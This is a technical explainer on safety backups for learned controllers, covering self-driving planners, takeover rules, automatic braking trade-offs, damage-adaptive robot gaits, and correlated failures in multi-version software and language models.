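# Backups, override rules and human intervention for learned controllers, and the cost of trying them on live users

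## Learned controllers, how they go wrong, and the ways to contain them

A learned controller is software that chooses actions using a policy acquired through training or evolution, not one written by a programmer. A policy maps what the software senses to what it does next. Learned controllers steer cars and robots, set insulin doses, trade on financial markets and operate computer accounts for their owners. They can work well for long stretches and then behave erratically, acting abruptly or inappropriately in certain situations.

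Designers therefore add a backup, which is any second means of control that can take over from the main controller. An override replaces the main controller's command with one from a rule, a backup or a person. Backups are much older than machine learning. Aircraft have long carried three copies of some control components so that two working ones can outvote a faulty one. Copying helps less with a learned controller because three copies of one policy make the same mistake at the same moment, so the backup has to be different from the main controller.

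UniAD, a research model for automated driving, takes in camera images and returns six waypoints, the positions the car should reach at half-second intervals over the next three seconds. Engineers didn't write a rule for choosing those points. They gave the model recordings of human driving and adjusted its internal numbers until its paths came close to the human ones. A hand-written planner computes its six points in steps that a programmer can read. It lays a grid over the road, blocks the cells that a parked car occupies, searches the rest for the lowest-penalty path that a real car could steer, and picks speeds that keep clear of where other vehicles will probably be.

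Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, ran hand-written and learned planners on the same 436 scenarios in a photorealistic simulator. The hand-written planners used the output of UniAD's own perception software, so any difference in driving came from the planning. In one scenario, a car is stopped 20 metres ahead. The learned planner drives into it after four seconds, while the best hand-written planner passes it on the left. Across all the scenarios, the best hand-written planner scored 41.8 out of 100 and the learned one scored 32.0.

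Hand-written driving is not simply safer than learned driving. Look tried sixteen hand-written planners, and seven scored below UniAD's learned planner. Against cars that steered straight at the vehicle, even the best one gained nothing, because the forecasts it relied on did not anticipate the turn. A newer learned model scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) explains that carmakers moved towards learning partly because the range of possible driving situations is effectively unbounded, so engineers can spend years adding rules for rare ones without reaching the end. Models trained on millions of hours of driving respond sensibly to roadworks and emergency vehicles that nobody programmed them to handle.

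### Why testing leaves gaps, and why failures come suddenly

The same unbounded range makes it impossible to test every case. Just twenty yes-or-no facts about a street, such as whether it is raining or whether there is a cyclist on the left, give more than a million combinations, even before speeds and distances are varied. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has a well-funded testing effort. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company simulates tens of billions of miles on top of those it drives, and still considers it impossible to find every rare case on the road.

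Training data has a related gap. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) points out that recordings of good drivers contain many successful manoeuvres but few failures or recoveries. A policy trained on them is shown what the driver did, but seldom which nearby alternatives would have ended in a crash. This helps explain why failures can be abrupt. If training rewards closeness to the human path, a path half a metre to one side counts as nearly right, though it may run through a cyclist. Learned planners also pick up shortcuts. Look lists several that earlier researchers found, including copying what the human driver did a moment before, which works on most stretches of road but fails when the car needs to start braking.

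A policy of this kind also does not necessarily stop when it meets a scene unlike anything in its training. It returns six waypoints, just as it does for an ordinary street, and the waypoints look no different. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at Waymo, made a similar point in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". Waymo competes with companies that rely on a single learned system, so the remark is partly salesmanship, but the worry is reasonable, and something outside the policy has to detect these failures.

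### A second controller, a fallback rule, or a person

One answer is to install a second controller that works differently from the main one. NVIDIA's driver-assistance system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses a learned system for the core driving and runs a "classical" safety system in parallel. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the company's driving software, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026). Some such monitor is essential, but *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) stresses that a safeguard at this level needs both a backup and a condition for switching to it, because an alarm alone doesn't change where the car is going.

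The backup controller need not drive as well as the main one, but it has to keep the vehicle safe or make it safe again. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this asymmetry as the foundation of the design, and engineers have worked out formal conditions for switching between the two controllers. If both run all the time, the switch can take a fraction of a second. How early the monitor detects the problem usually matters more, since even a perfect switch is useless once the car can no longer brake in time. Waymo uses a variant in which a separate, AI-based validation layer checks every path the main software proposes against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo describes this layer as independent, though an outsider would want to know how much training data it shares with the main software.

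A fallback rule is simpler. It is a hand-written instruction for what the system does when the main controller has failed or can no longer be trusted. For a car, the instruction is usually to stop. The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is a legal example of such a rule. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The system continuously checks itself for faults and monitors the driver for signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. When it reaches a limit, it signals the driver to take over, and it must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the stopping manoeuvre begins no earlier than ten seconds after the request,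 with braking that should not exceed 4 m/s². After a severe failure, the car may start stopping at once and brake harder. A car that holds 130 km/h for the ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² covers about 360 metres before braking and 160 metres while braking, so it stops about 19 seconds and half a kilometre after the first request. A rule this short is easy to inspect, but it covers only the situations its drafters thought of, and a car stopped in a traffic lane can itself be a hazard.

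The remaining safeguard is a person who intervenes. The software may detect the trouble and alert the person, or the person may have to notice it unaided, perhaps after hours in which nothing went wrong. Either way, the handover is slow and its duration varies widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how drivers regain control. It cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the average time from the request to the first deliberate steering or braking was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 19 metres in the shortest of these mean times and 550 metres in the longest. The distribution also has a long tail of slow responders, so a warning time that suits the average driver is too short for many others.

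Real cars sometimes give drivers even less warning. In the road tests of *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two vehicles asked the driver to take over about half a second before they left their lane. Warning drivers much earlier only partly solves the problem. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes get worse again when the warning time is longer than necessary, and drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, concludes that a robot needs a safe way to wait if a person may take longer to respond than the situation allows. A system with a human backup therefore generally also needs a fallback rule for when the person doesn't respond in time.

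### Missed activations, false activations and shared failures

A demand is a situation in which the backup is needed. A missed activation is a demand on which the backup does not act, and a false activation is an override that was not needed. For any given detector, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Suppose an automatic brake estimates the chance of a collision in every situation the car meets, and ten out of 100,000 situations are real demands. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is general.

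| The brake acts when the estimated chance of collision exceeds | Demands met | Missed activations | False activations | Share of activations that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 4 | 2 | 75% |
| 50% | 8 | 2 | 40 | 17% |
| 10% | 9 | 1 | 900 | 1% |

Going from the least to the most sensitive setting prevents three more collisions and adds 898 needless stops. Because real emergencies are so rare, most of the stops will be needless even if the detector is seldom wrong about ordinary traffic. Each needless stop may be harmless or may cause a rear-end collision, and people who experience enough of them start looking for a way to turn the system off. A better detector can reduce both missed and needless stops, while changing the threshold only reduces one by increasing the other.

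US regulators require tests for both missed and false activations in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the federal rule for brakes that act when a driver does not. The main controller there is usually a human, but the trade-off between the two errors is the same. To test for missed activations, a car approaches stopped, slower and braking vehicles, and dummies that stand in the road, cross it or walk along it. It must not touch any of them. To test for false activations, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. Any braking the system adds must stay below 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. These two scenes cover few of the harmless things a sensor might mistake for an obstacle. The standard is due to apply to vehicles built from September 2029,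 but *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes litigation and a government freeze that have left carmakers unsure whether and when it will take effect.

A single event or weakness can also disable the main controller and its backup together, or many backups at once. This is called a common-cause failure. Suppose the main controller fails on one trip in 1,000, and the backup fails one time in 100 when it is needed. If the failures are unrelated, both fail on one trip in 100,000. But if half of the main controller's failures come from a blinded camera that the backup also depends on, both fail on roughly one trip in 2,000, which is fifty times as often.

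Look's simulations suggest how large the overlap can be. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those, the best hand-written planner completed the route, so the learned planning was to blame. In another 131, the hand-written planner also hit a car. Both planners used the same perception software, so a shared blind spot is a likely cause, although Look could not separate perception errors from planning errors. Each planner drove its own run from the start, so the experiment did not test a handover partway through.

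### Rare use and first trials in public

A good main controller rarely needs its backup, which may go months without being used. Developers can and should test the backup in simulation or on a closed track, but they can stage only the situations they have thought of. Waymo maintains that driving with nobody at the wheel reveals situations that simulation and supervised driving miss. The company has an obvious interest in presenting its own mileage as irreplaceable, but the claim fits what is known about the gaps in testing, and regulators seem to accept some version of it. In June 2026, a UN forum approved rules that require manufacturers to prove their systems in simulation, on tracks and in real-world trials, and to keep monitoring them after deployment (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Under the United Nations notice (2026), member countries have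 six months from 30 July 2026 to object to the draft regulation, so it is not yet in force.

The first real trials of a backup often happen in public. Live testing means finding out how a system or its backup performs while real users or bystanders are exposed to it, and it can take a very large amount of testing to justify confidence in either.

Not everyone exposed to the risk has a choice about it. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the lane-keeping system may start only after a deliberate action by the driver, who in that sense agrees to its use and gets a more restful journey. That agreement may be poorly informed, since few buyers can know how often their car's backup has had to act. The driver in the next lane has not agreed to anything. The regulation requires the system to be free of unreasonable risk for "the vehicle occupants or any other road users", which gives both groups the same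 formal protection, but only the occupants can decline the risk by leaving the system off.

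## Evolved backups: robots that switch to another way of moving

Evolutionary search, one way to produce a learned controller, can also produce a backup that differs from the main controller, without a second design team. The search tries thousands of candidates, and some of those it rejects may still work when the best one fails.

The search is modelled on natural selection. A programmer writes a function that scores how well a controller does the task. A computer generates random controllers, then repeatedly scores them, discards the worst and makes slightly altered copies of the rest. In *Evolving Symbolic Controllers*, Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag (2003) did this for a small simulated robot with two motors that had to drive around an arena without hitting anything. In each generation, 30 parents produced 150 offspring, and the best 30 offspring became the next parents. A run lasted 250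 generations and took one to three hours.

The score rewarded fast, straight driving, and a collision ended the attempt. In half of the first runs with one type of controller, the robot scored highly by jerking back and forth at full speed without getting anywhere, which worked because the simulator left out inertia. The researchers then changed the score so that only forward movement counted. A backup evolved in simulation can also depend on such a flaw, and its owner may find out only when the backup is needed.

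### Spares left over from the search

Engineers usually protect electronics against faults by duplicating parts. In *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, Thompson proposed making fault tolerance part of the task, so that evolution would produce circuits insensitive to faults, and tried this on an evolved control circuit for a robot. The circuit stored its rules in a small memory, and each fault was one stuck bit in that memory. Once the population contained a good controller, Thompson continued the search with the most damaging fault present. The search eventually produced controllers that could tolerate any single stuck bit without spare parts.

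Evolution can also produce backups that engineers did not plan. A run ends with a whole population of solutions, and engineers normally use only the best one. Populational fault tolerance means that if a fault disables the best solution, another member of the population still does the job. Thompson and other researchers at the University of Sussex examined more than 80 evolved circuits to find out where this property comes from.

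The researchers proposed that these spares exist because evolution builds each design by modifying earlier ones. Remnants of an older, different design can survive in parts of the genetic description that the current best circuit doesn't use. In some members of the population, the older design is still active, and it may not rely on the broken component. To test whether a varied population was necessary, they evolved a circuit along a single line of descent and made 50 copies, each with one bit changed. The copies tolerated faults about as well as an ordinary population did, which suggests that the spares came from the circuit's history.

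Using this explanation, the researchers correctly predicted in over 80% of cases whether a given fault would leave a working spare. The effect appeared only in certain classes of circuit.

Backups can also come from separate searches. In an experiment with oscillators, engineers ran sixteen searches in isolation from one another. When a fault disabled the best oscillator, one of the others often still performed fairly well. However, separately produced versions can share weaknesses, as the next section describes.

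If no spare works, a new search can look for a design that works despite the fault. Lohn, Larchev and DeMara tried this for spacecraft electronics in *Evolutionary Fault Recovery in a Virtex FPGA*, using a chip that software can rewire. They simulated a fault in a circuit that tracks the direction of a rotating shaft, then evolved a new circuit for the faulty chip. One of two full-length runs produced a perfect circuit, after 623 generations. That circuit depended on the fault, and its accuracy fell to 93.8% when the researchers removed the fault.

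The simulated runs took about 45 hours each, while early trials on a real chip took less than five minutes, even with 20 faults. Either delay is acceptable in the system Lohn and colleagues had in mind, because a duplicate chip carries on the work during the repair, but a walking robot with a broken leg generally has no duplicate to take over.

### A map of 13,000 gaits

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, did the slow part of the search before the robot was damaged. Their robot had six legs and 18 motors. Its gait depended on 36 numbers, which set how far the joints swung and when. Each number could take 21 values, so the number of possible gaits has 48 digits.

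The Intelligent Trial and Error method sorts possible gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Five values for each of six legs make 15,625 types of gait. An evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites then looks for the fastest gait of each type, using a physics simulation of the undamaged robot on flat ground.

MAP-Elites starts with 400 random gaits. It then repeatedly picks a gait from the map and makes an altered copy, in which each of the 36 numbers has a 5% chance of changing. It simulates the copy walking for five seconds and records the distance and the type of gait. The copy enters the map if the map has no gait of that type yet, or if it walks farther than the one already there. The researchers repeated this 40 million times, which took about two weeks on one computer but has to be done only once for each robot design. The finished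 map held about 13,000 gaits.

MAP-Elites keeps a mediocre gait that hardly uses the middle left leg if it is the fastest of its type, whereas an ordinary evolutionary search would discard it. When the researchers removed that leg from the real robot, such gaits were among the few that still worked well.

### How the robot chooses its next trial

The robot estimates its speed with a depth camera. When its performance falls by more than a set amount, it starts trying gaits from the map. It doesn't need to identify which part has broken.

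At first, the predicted distance for each gait is the distance from the simulation. The software corrects these predictions using a Gaussian process, a statistical model which here assumes that the simulation is wrong by similar amounts for similar gaits. After the first trial, the correction is:

new prediction = old prediction + s × (measured distance − predicted distance)

The factor s is close to 1 for the gait just tried and falls towards 0 for gaits that use the legs very differently. After several trials, the software uses all the results together.

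Suppose the robot has lost a leg and tries gait A, which should cover 1.60 metres in five seconds. It covers only 0.20 metres, a shortfall of 1.40 metres. These distances are invented, but the values of s follow from the settings of Cully and colleagues.

| Gait | Difference from gait A | s | Prediction before the trial | Prediction after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0.999 | 1.60 m | 0.20 m |
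| B | One leg's ground time differs by 25 percentage points | 0.753 | 1.55 m | 0.50 m |
| C | Four legs' ground times differ by 50 points each | 0.063 | 1.40 m | 1.31 m |

Gait B looked almost as good as A before the trial. It now looks poor, although the robot never tried it, and C ranks above both. One failed trial can lower the expected performance of hundreds of similar gaits, which is why the search needs so few trials.

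To choose the next gait to try, the software adds a bonus for uncertainty to each gait's prediction. The bonus is worth at most 5 centimetres in this example, so the robot may try a gait unlike any tried so far instead of one with a slightly higher prediction. Choosing each test from a model's predictions and uncertainties is called Bayesian optimisation.

The search stops when a tried gait covers at least 90% of the best distance still predicted anywhere on the map. If gait C covers 1.25 metres and the best remaining prediction is 1.30 metres, the threshold is 1.17 metres and the robot keeps C. A slightly faster gait may go untried, but the robot avoids the extra trials needed to find it. The researchers also set a limit of 20 trials, which the robot reached in only 2 of 240 experiments.

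### How well the robot recovered

Cully and colleagues tested the robot in six conditions, with 40 runs in each. They compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait in which three legs support the robot while the other three swing forward. The table gives the median speed after the search.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
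| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

The robot regained about half to three-quarters of its undamaged speed with a shortened, unpowered or missing leg, or with two missing legs. The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because nobody adapted it to the damage. An engineer who knew which leg was missing could probably write a better one. The advantage of the search is that nobody has to identify the damage or prepare a separate plan for every possible injury.

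Across these four kinds of damage, the median recovery took 66 seconds and eight trials. The paper's summary gives the adaptation time as less than two minutes. That holds for most runs, but the slowest 5% took at least 134 seconds and at least 16 trials.

The map accounts for most of the method's success. When the researchers applied standard Bayesian optimisation directly to the 36 numbers, without the map, it didn't find a working gait. The method also worked on a robot arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. The researchers tested the arm with 14 kinds of damage, such as a joint stuck at 45 degrees, and it usually got within 5 centimetres of the bin's centre in under 30 seconds and fewer than ten trials.

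### The cost of trying gaits on a real body

Each of those trials is a real movement by a damaged machine, and the score measures only how far the robot gets. Cully and colleagues mention that some damage may make the robot flip over. Its camera then gives nonsensical distances, so the software records anything below zero or above two metres as zero. A fall therefore scores no worse than standing still. The search learns to avoid gaits that end in a fall only because they cover no ground, and usually after the robot has fallen at least once.

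The risk of damage adds up over a search. If each trial had a 1% chance of breaking something, the total risk would be about 8% over eight trials and 15% over sixteen. At 5% per trial, it would be about 34% and 56%. These rates are invented, and the real ones depend on the machine. A heavy humanoid may break the first time it falls, while a small robot may fall many times on a laboratory floor without harm.

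People nearby are also at risk. One fault in the arm experiment was a joint permanently offset by 45 degrees. An arm with that fault swings through places its software predicts will be empty, and in a kitchen or hospital ward somebody may be standing there. That person would be part of a live test they hadn't agreed to. Neither the map nor the score includes any information about bystanders.

The robot must also be able to fail a trial safely. A six-legged robot can stand still between trials, but a car at 100 km/h travels 1.8 kilometres in 66 seconds, and a drone that has lost a rotor may hit the ground before its second trial. Vehicles like these need a backup that works the first time, such as the verified controllers discussed under the Simplex architecture.

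Deciding when to start the search is also difficult. If soft ground slows a healthy robot, a sensitive trigger causes a false activation, and the robot runs a series of needless trials. A missed activation occurs if a cracked leg still carries the robot at normal speed, and the problem may go undetected until the leg gives way. Cully and colleagues leave the threshold to the user and the effect of starting too early to future research. In their laboratory, a false activation would have wasted little time, since a search on the undamaged robot typically took three trials and 24 seconds. Three needless trials could be dangerous near people or on a staircase.

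### Safer trials and what they give up

One remedy is a safety-aware version of the method that predicts danger as well as distance for each gait. It might estimate, for instance, how hard the body will hit the ground. It corrects both estimates after every trial, then favours gaits that will probably stay within a set limit. Jean-Baptiste Mouret, one of the designers of Intelligent Trial and Error, tested such a version with colleagues in 2016 on a simulated damaged humanoid that had to crawl. The humanoid made fewer unsafe trials than with the original method and, when only safe gaits were compared, crawled faster.

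Avoiding risky gaits may rule out the fastest one. Suppose gait C in the earlier example is expected to cover 1.31 metres with a 10% chance of a fall, while gait D is expected to cover 1.05 metres with a 1% chance. A robot that chooses D gives up a fifth of its speed for a tenfold reduction in risk. This is worthwhile for most robots, but perhaps not for one that has to leave a burning building. The risk estimates also start from a simulation of an intact robot, so they are least certain during the first trials after an injury.

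*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a successor called reset-free trial and error, which also prepares a map with MAP-Elites. The robot starts each trial where the last one ended, so nobody has to risk approaching a malfunctioning machine to carry it back to the start. The method relies on some of the intact robot's good gaits still working after the damage, which is true mainly of complex bodies, such as humanoids and robots with many legs. A robot with two driven wheels and one dead motor has few other ways to move, even with a large map.

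Designers can also restrict what enters the map. In *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms*, Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues (2020) evolved a collection of behaviours for groups of drones that survey an area, maintain a radio network and locate transmitters at the same time. Each behaviour balances the three tasks differently, and a human operator can switch behaviours as needs change. The researchers would have preferred to evolve new behaviours in flight, but limited computing power and the need for quick reactions ruled this out.

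Earlier flights had shown that real drones react more slowly than simulated ones, and many controller settings were so aggressive that they made the real drones oscillate. Engebraaten and colleagues therefore limited the simulated drones to a speed of 10 m/s and an acceleration of 1 m/s². These limits made every behaviour in the collection gentler, including those that a real drone could have flown safely at higher speed.

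MAP-Elites keeps the best result it has seen for each type of behaviour, so a mediocre controller can hold its place after one lucky simulation. In experiments, simulating each candidate several times made the collection more reliable, and a moderate number of repeats gave much of the benefit without a large increase in computing time. For a backup, the extra simulations are probably worthwhile, because otherwise the weak candidates are discovered on the real machine.

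*Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need a stored collection. A learned policy adjusts a circuit's logic gates and can keep adjusting them after damage. Before any damage, the policy built circuits that reversed a string of bits perfectly and reached accuracies of 0.96 on addition and 0.84 on multiplication. When the researchers then forced 20% of the gates to output zero, circuits controlled by the policy recovered after each round of damage, while the performance of circuits without repair declined.

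The repaired circuits settled into various new arrangements that did the same job, rather than returning to their original form. The backup therefore didn't exist until the damage occurred, and nobody could have inspected it in advance. This is manageable for arithmetic, because an engineer can check a repaired circuit's answers against known sums before relying on it, but a robot has to try walking with a new gait to find out whether it works.

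## Independent versions that fail together

A designer with several controllers for the same job, whether evolved spares or versions built by separate teams, can run them all at once and add a voter, which passes on the output that most of them agree on. Aircraft do this with triplicated components.

The case for voting rests on a short calculation. Suppose three versions each fail on a share p of inputs, and the failure of one makes the failure of another neither more nor less likely. Two particular versions fail while the third works with probability p²(1 − p), and there are three ways to choose the two. All three fail with probability p³. The probability that a majority fails is therefore:

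3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If three versions fail independently, each on one input in 100, a majority of them fails on about three inputs in 10,000. If each fails on one in 1,000, a majority fails on about three in a million. Majority voting raises the failure rate when each version fails on more than half of inputs. For example, if each is wrong on 60% of inputs, the majority is wrong on about 65%.

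N-version programming applies this idea to software. Separate teams write programs from the same specification without talking to each other, and the system chooses its output by a vote among the programs. The calculation holds only if the programs fail independently, and for years engineers mostly assumed that they did.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same anti-missile program. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests,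 so that the tests would not filter out faults the programs shared.

The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their 241 outputs per case with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst program failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those.

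Programs that fail independently will still sometimes fail together by chance. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) uses the individual failure rates to calculate an expected 127 such coincidences. The standard deviation of that count would be about 11. Knight and Leveson observed ten times as many coincidences as expected, a difference of 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

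Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. The common faults involved programs from both universities, so local teaching doesn't explain the overlap.

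### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the study. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics called the programming process casual and the 200-case test too small. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 cases were used only to decide which programs entered the experiment. The students' programs also failed far less often than those in the only UCLA experiment with published individual failure rates, though Knight and Leveson conceded that the UCLA test cases may have been harder.

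The critics also pointed to a later UCLA study that found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a voter compares outputs, and two different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input. Knight and Leveson found many such cases in their own programs. The UCLA study had not tested whether failures coincided more often than they would by chance. A NASA team that included one of the critics ran that test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

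The stronger objections are that the programs were only a few hundred lines each and that the programmers were students. Knight and Leveson answered that the rival studies had the same weaknesses, which is true but doesn't remove the weaknesses from their own. They had limited their conclusion to this one application from the start, and they did not claim that voting was useless.

The remaining disagreement was over what counts as a failure. One critic argued that if most versions fail but give different wrong answers, the voter finds no majority and the system does not act on a wrong result. Knight and Leveson counted this as a failure because the system had not delivered an answer. Which view is right depends on whether the machine can safely do nothing, which is usually possible for a train that can stop at a red signal but not for an aircraft in mid-air.

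### Why hard inputs make independent teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee had already shown in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) why such results were likely. Their argument holds even if the teams have no contact and work differently, as long as they find the same inputs difficult.

Imagine all the programs that competent programmers might write for a specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it, which is a measure of how difficult the input is. Now pick two programs at random. On a given input, each fails with probability θ(x), and because the picks are independent, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system meets in use gives the overall probability that both fail:

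average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

This rearranges the definition of variance. The independence calculation includes only the squared average and leaves out the variance, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In practice, two programs therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy, with a failure probability of 0.001, and 10% are hard, with a failure probability of 0.1.

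| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | All inputs | Prediction from independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0109 | 0.0109 |
| Both of two versions fail | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.00100 | 0.00012 |
| A majority of three fails | 0.000003 | 0.028 | 0.0028 | 0.00035 |

Two versions fail together about 8.4 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, because 92% of all failures occur on the hard inputs. When one version has failed, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too. Voting among three versions still helps, but it makes failures only about four times rarer, compared with 31 times if failures were independent.

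Eckhardt and Lee analyzed a more finely graded case in which a single program fails on two of every 10,000 inputs. Getting below one failure in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but it takes 17 under their model. They also showed that adding versions can make a system worse. If 60% of programmers get a certain input wrong, adding versions to the vote makes a wrong result on that input more likely.

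The result describes the average over many possible pairs of programs, so a particular pair can do better. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to teams that deliberately use different methods, and found that this makes simultaneous failures less likely. In the example above, if the second method also struggles with 10% of inputs, but a different 10%, the two versions fail together on about 0.00002 of inputs, less than a fifth of what independence predicts. It is hard to find methods whose difficult inputs differ in this way.

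### The same experiment with AI programmers

AI systems have made extra versions easy to produce. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents built on 23 models and had each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

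The most common mistake was in a condition that depends on the smallest circle containing three points. Many programs instead computed the circle through all three, which is much larger for a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by agents from different companies. Of 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

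Ron and colleagues then tested voting in every possible trio of the 48 programs. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of the trios never failed. The other trios averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. Voting seems to have removed the faults found in only one program, including those of a program that failed 10,469 times, but it gave almost no protection when two members of a trio shared the circle mistake.

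### Trained models agree on wrong answers

Developers of learned controllers have no specification to misread, but they often use similar training data. The largest measurements of shared errors come from language models, whose answers are easy to collect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. For 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but the cause makes little difference to a voter comparing the models' outputs.

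Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a vote among them may be less likely to correct the mistakes that remain.

The correlation of errors measures this overlap on a scale from 0 for independent versions to 1 for versions that always err together. If each pair of n versions has a correlation of ρ, the n versions are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies this formula to groups of related models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.591 between different models that estimated unknown quantities. By the formula, 30 such estimates are worth 1.65 independent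 ones, and adding more models could not raise that above 1.7. Thirty estimates from one model were typically worth about 1.1.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

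### Changing the data, the design or the sensor

Developers can try to make their versions err differently. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small image-recognition networks and varied one factor at a time. When both networks learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 on handwritten letters and about 0.73 on small photographs. Training them on separate images lowered the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65. Using a different starting point for training, or adding a layer to one network, had almost no effect on the correlations.

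These correlations are very high for a backup. If two versions each fail with a small probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with a probability of about ρp + p². At a correlation of 0.58, the second network fails in more than half of the cases where the first does. Much lower correlations also matter, since the 8.4-fold excess in the worked example corresponds to a correlation of only 0.08. Gottschalk and colleagues could train networks to have uncorrelated errors, but this made them less accurate. Giving each network a different view of the same object helped most, though still far less than independence would have.

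Larger differences in design do seem to matter. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran object detectors on images from a driving simulator. One detector made errors on 19.4% of objects, counting both misses and false detections. When five copies of it processed images from cameras up to 1.2 metres apart, all five shared an error on 9.7% of objects. When five different detectors processed the same camera's image, all five shared an error on 4.4%. Two detectors from the same product family had roughly twice as many errors in common as the best-matched pair of different designs. Gottschalk and colleagues compared networks that differed by a single layer, which probably explains why they saw so little effect.

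Fewer shared errors did not always mean better results, because the voter still had to pick the right answer. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the best single detector reached 0.588. Four different detectors reached 0.609 with a rule that kept anything at least half of them had found. Adding a fifth, weaker detector lowered the score to 0.559. The five-camera vote scored 0.374, partly because the outer cameras had a poor view of some objects.

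Different types of sensor can fail for different physical reasons, so using several types gives some protection. Low sun, for example, may blind a camera while radar continues to measure distances. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that this protection can fail when software delays or freezes the data before the car combines it, or when a calibration error shifts the sensors' positions relative to one another, even though each sensor appears to work normally on its own.

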